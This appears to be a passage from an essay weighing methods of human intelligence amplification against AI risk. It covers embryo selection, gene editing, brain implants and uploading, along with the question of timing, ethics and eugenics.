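Choosing from more embryos brings diminishing returns. Going from ten embryos to a hundred increases the gain in intelligence by only about 60%, and a normal round of IVF produces about five usable embryos. A better genetic score helps more, since one that explains four times as much of the variation in intelligence doubles the gain.

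The last column is based on a figure from Herasight, an American company that sells embryo screening. A commenter at the online magazine Aporia tried the company's calculator and got a gain of about 7 IQ points from ten embryos. By the formula, this requires a score that explains about 18% of the differences in IQ, more than four times as much as the 2019 score explains. The 7-point figure also assumes that the best embryo is certain to implant. If each embryo has only a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and the parents try them in order from best to worst, the expected gain falls to about 5 points.

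People who don't sell embryo selection have reached similar estimates. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist calculated a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. In *Embryo selection*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen put the upper limit at 9 points for scores that use common genetic variants. The geneticist's estimate differs from the seller's by only a point, and the two disagree mainly about how much the gain matters. The geneticist pointed out that the same person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Parents could therefore never notice the gain in one child, though an average gain over thousands of children would still be real.

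A couple who pay for screening cannot count on the average gain either. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents with ten embryos and a genetic score that explains 15% of the differences in IQ. The chosen child's IQ would most likely be between 88 and 125, compared with 73 to 127 without selection. The first range also uses information about the parents, which narrows it. The chosen child would still have about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100. They also tested scores for height in 28 real families with about ten children each. Scores predict height much better than IQ, but in most of these families the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

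All these estimates may be too high, because polygenic scores tend to predict differences between siblings less accurately. Children with high scores often grow up in better-off homes, so a score partly reflects the home. This improves predictions about unrelated people but does not help in choosing between embryos from the same parents.

The gain is far too small for Benson-Tilsen's purpose. Among 100,000 ordinary children, about 135 have an IQ above 145. If selection raised their average by 7 points, about 560 would. There would be many more very clever people, but hardly any would be cleverer than the cleverest people already alive. The 2014 paper's abstract, which *[link] Shulman & Bostrom* reproduces, predicts significant but "likely not drastic" effects over fifty years.

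### Many generations in a laboratory

Shulman had proposed a more powerful method in 2009. In iterated embryo selection, scientists choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. Each round could take six months or less, so five rounds might take two and a half years, whereas five ordinary human generations take more than a century. *Iterated embryo selection* gives the possible gain in intelligence as several standard deviations.

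Benson-Tilsen estimated that methods of this family could raise an embryo's polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations for very roughly $100,000. A score that explains a little over 12% of the differences in IQ has a correlation of about 0.35 with IQ. If this is rounded down to one-third, a rise of ten standard deviations in the score would raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

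This is still less than half of his target of seven. To reach the target from average parents, he would need a score with a correlation of 0.7, which would explain about half of the differences. Otherwise, the parents would have to be exceptional already. The calculation also depends on the variants' effects continuing to add up far beyond the range anyone has measured. A child who carried nearly every favourable variant might gain much less than the sum of their effects, or might not be healthy.

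The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active, and an embryo will not develop properly unless these marks are right. Scientists have turned mouse stem cells into eggs that produced healthy young, but they have not managed this with human cells. In 2025 researchers in Oregon made human eggs from the DNA of skin cells and fertilised them. Most stopped growing within days, and those that grew longer had abnormal chromosomes. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm by 2033, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. But repeated selection would need the technique to work reliably many times in a row.

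The method would also change what it means to be a parent, because the children would be less closely related to the people who raised them and more closely related to one another. Repeated crossing within one family would bring harmful recessive genes together, so scientists would have to start with many donors or use much of the selection to remove those genes.

### Editing genes

Gene editing would change DNA directly instead of relying on chance to produce a good combination. Changes made in an embryo would reach every cell. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, twin girls he had tried to protect from HIV by disabling one gene. Raising intelligence would take far more edits. If each correct edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits. Each cut in the DNA also risks damage, so the risk would grow with the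 number of edits.

Editing also requires better knowledge than selection does. A polygenic score can work by using a variant that does nothing itself but usually lies next to one that matters. Choosing an embryo with this marker will probably also bring the variant that matters, but editing in only the marker will have no effect.

Editing adult brains would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and the patient could consent. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease using a gene-editing drug they had designed for that one child. The drug had to reach only the liver, where the particles that carry such drugs tend to collect. Reaching billions of cells throughout the brain is much harder. Benson-Tilsen also noted that many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood. He thought a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ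 points, was an optimistic limit.

### Connecting brains to machines and to each other

McCaleb and many technology executives prefer brain-computer interfaces, which use electrodes surgically placed in the brain to exchange signals with a computer. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reported that Elon Musk planned for his company Neuralink to produce more implants that year, partly so that humans could keep up with superintelligent AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang wanted to delay having children until such devices could make the children more intelligent.

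Existing brain implants let paralysed people move a cursor or type by thinking, which restores an ability most people already have. A fast connection to a computer would not obviously make someone more intelligent, because nobody knows how to write a program that would improve a person's thoughts as they pass through it.

Benson-Tilsen thought connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue was more promising, since neurons can learn to use one another's signals. He pointed out that long-distance wiring makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between distant regions matters for intelligence. Electrodes and cables might add more of this wiring. They might even join two people's brains, and such a link could need far fewer connections to be useful. Neither he nor anyone else has given an evidence-based estimate of the gain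 in IQ points.

He estimated that a large effect would take more than a million connections, while current implants have fewer than ten thousand. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so surgeons cannot simply implant more of them. The delay depends on when engineers solve this problem, but adults could then benefit without waiting for a new generation.

### Copying a brain

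Uploading would be the most powerful method if it worked, because a scanned brain running as software could think faster, copy itself and test changes to its own mind. The gain has no obvious upper limit.

In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone would not be enough to emulate it. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* explains that neurons also differ in the amounts of many membrane proteins, which affect how they process signals. A scan would have to measure at least dozens of these proteins. Benson-Tilsen added that scientists know little about what happens inside neurons over periods longer than a few seconds, although learning and thinking depend on it.

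A reader commenting on Tsvi's survey said that the prediction market Manifold gave brain emulation a 48% chance of arriving by 2039. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away, since traders prefer bets that pay out soon. If the market is right, the expected date has barely changed since 2000, when Yudkowsky guessed 2040.

Uploading is also less likely than the other methods to start from human values. If scientists copied the brain's capacity for abstract reasoning more accurately than its emotions, the upload might be very intelligent but not care about what the original person cared about. Bostrom's worry that work on uploading might produce a dangerous AI before it produces an upload also applies here.

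### Would the enhanced people arrive in time?

Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, doubted that human enhancement would achieve much before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. He also thought it could not keep people level with AI for more than a few weeks or months afterwards. AI would keep improving while brains stayed much the same, so a person with an AI implant would soon be an AI system with a small human part. Enhanced people could help only by making better decisions early on, for instance by aligning the first AGI.

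This is a strong objection to IA without a halt. Even if the forecast for 2033 is right, the first child from stem-cell eggs would not turn 25 until 2058, and children from repeated selection would be born later. AI could speed up the laboratory work, but it could not shorten childhood much. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, but that delay would end before any of these children left primary school.

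If the risk from other causes is about 0.1% a year, a halt of thirty years or more would not be very dangerous in itself, since the risk over thirty years totals about 3%. But a treaty would become harder to enforce as training methods improved, and would be weakest just when the enhanced people were starting work. Adult gene editing and brain implants would fit a shorter halt, but the evidence that they would raise intelligence by a large amount is weaker.

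Smarter people might also speed up the work the halt was meant to stop. Yudkowsky raised this in 2006, when he asked whether an evil enhanced human would be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. But an enhanced researcher with no evil intent could also join an AI company, for the same reasons ordinary researchers do, and parents cannot make a child work on safety instead.

Benson-Tilsen addressed this objection in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where he asked whether human intelligence amplification would raise or lower the risk from AI. He expected it to lower the risk, but he invited counterarguments and acknowledged that they might persuade him to give up the work. In January 2026 he published a second part on how enhancement could do harm. The answer depends a good deal on whether the halt holds, which would give enhanced people time to study safety before anybody builds a superintelligence.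 If it fails, they would contribute to both safety research and AI development, with no guarantee that safety would gain more.

### Side effects, access and eugenics

Genes that affect intelligence affect other traits too. Pearce described mice that scientists had given extra copies of a gene involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Selecting for intelligence has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose that the polygenic score for intelligence has a correlation of 0.2 with the score for some illness. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then raise the illness score by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, but raising the intelligence score by ten standard deviations would raise the illness score by two.

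Scientists could also select against the illness, though this would make the gain in intelligence smaller, and Benson-Tilsen hoped to make the children unusually healthy and sane. But they can select only against side effects they already know about. A trial would have to follow the children for decades to find the others, and the children could not have agreed to take part.

Access would be unequal at first. Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-machine interfaces* calls this a major ethical concern, and IVF is already too expensive for many families. Polygenic scores also work best for people of European ancestry, because most of the DNA studied came from them, so even free screening would help some families more than others. Iterated selection might eventually be cheaper, since a laboratory could spread the cost of one set of embryos over many children. Still, a government that paid for a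 few thousand geniuses to solve the problem of AI would create the kind of elite that worried Vinge.

The accusation of eugenics is harder to dismiss here than it was against the Singularitarians of 2000, because selecting embryos for intelligence means deciding what sort of people should be born. Biopolitical Times' *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams* pointed out that one company announced it had screened embryos for polygenic traits while Karavani and colleagues were finding little benefit. Defenders reply that the eugenicists of the twentieth century sterilised people by force, while parents would use these methods by choice. That difference matters a great deal, but choices can become hard to refuse once schools and employers expect the results. A programme to produce people for a particular task also serves a purpose beyond what the parents want.

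Surveys have so far found that only 13% to 28% of people approve of screening embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that IVF was about as unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply. The comparison is encouraging for supporters, but IVF gave infertile couples a child, while embryo selection offers a slightly different child to people who can already have one.

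### Intelligence and wisdom

The plan also assumes that much more intelligent people would handle AI more wisely. Benson-Tilsen included wisdom and judgement among the abilities he wanted to increase. But scientists have no polygenic score for wisdom, so he proposed to select for IQ, which he called a very imperfect measure but good enough for the purpose.

People with higher IQs tend to do better at school and at work, and people who reason well should be better at finding flaws in a safety plan. But people who see a danger may still help create it, as Shane Legg's career shows. Yudkowsky was a very clever teenager, but he still took about four years to notice that he was wrong to believe a superintelligence would be kind. A cleverer person might have noticed sooner, or might have found better arguments for the belief.
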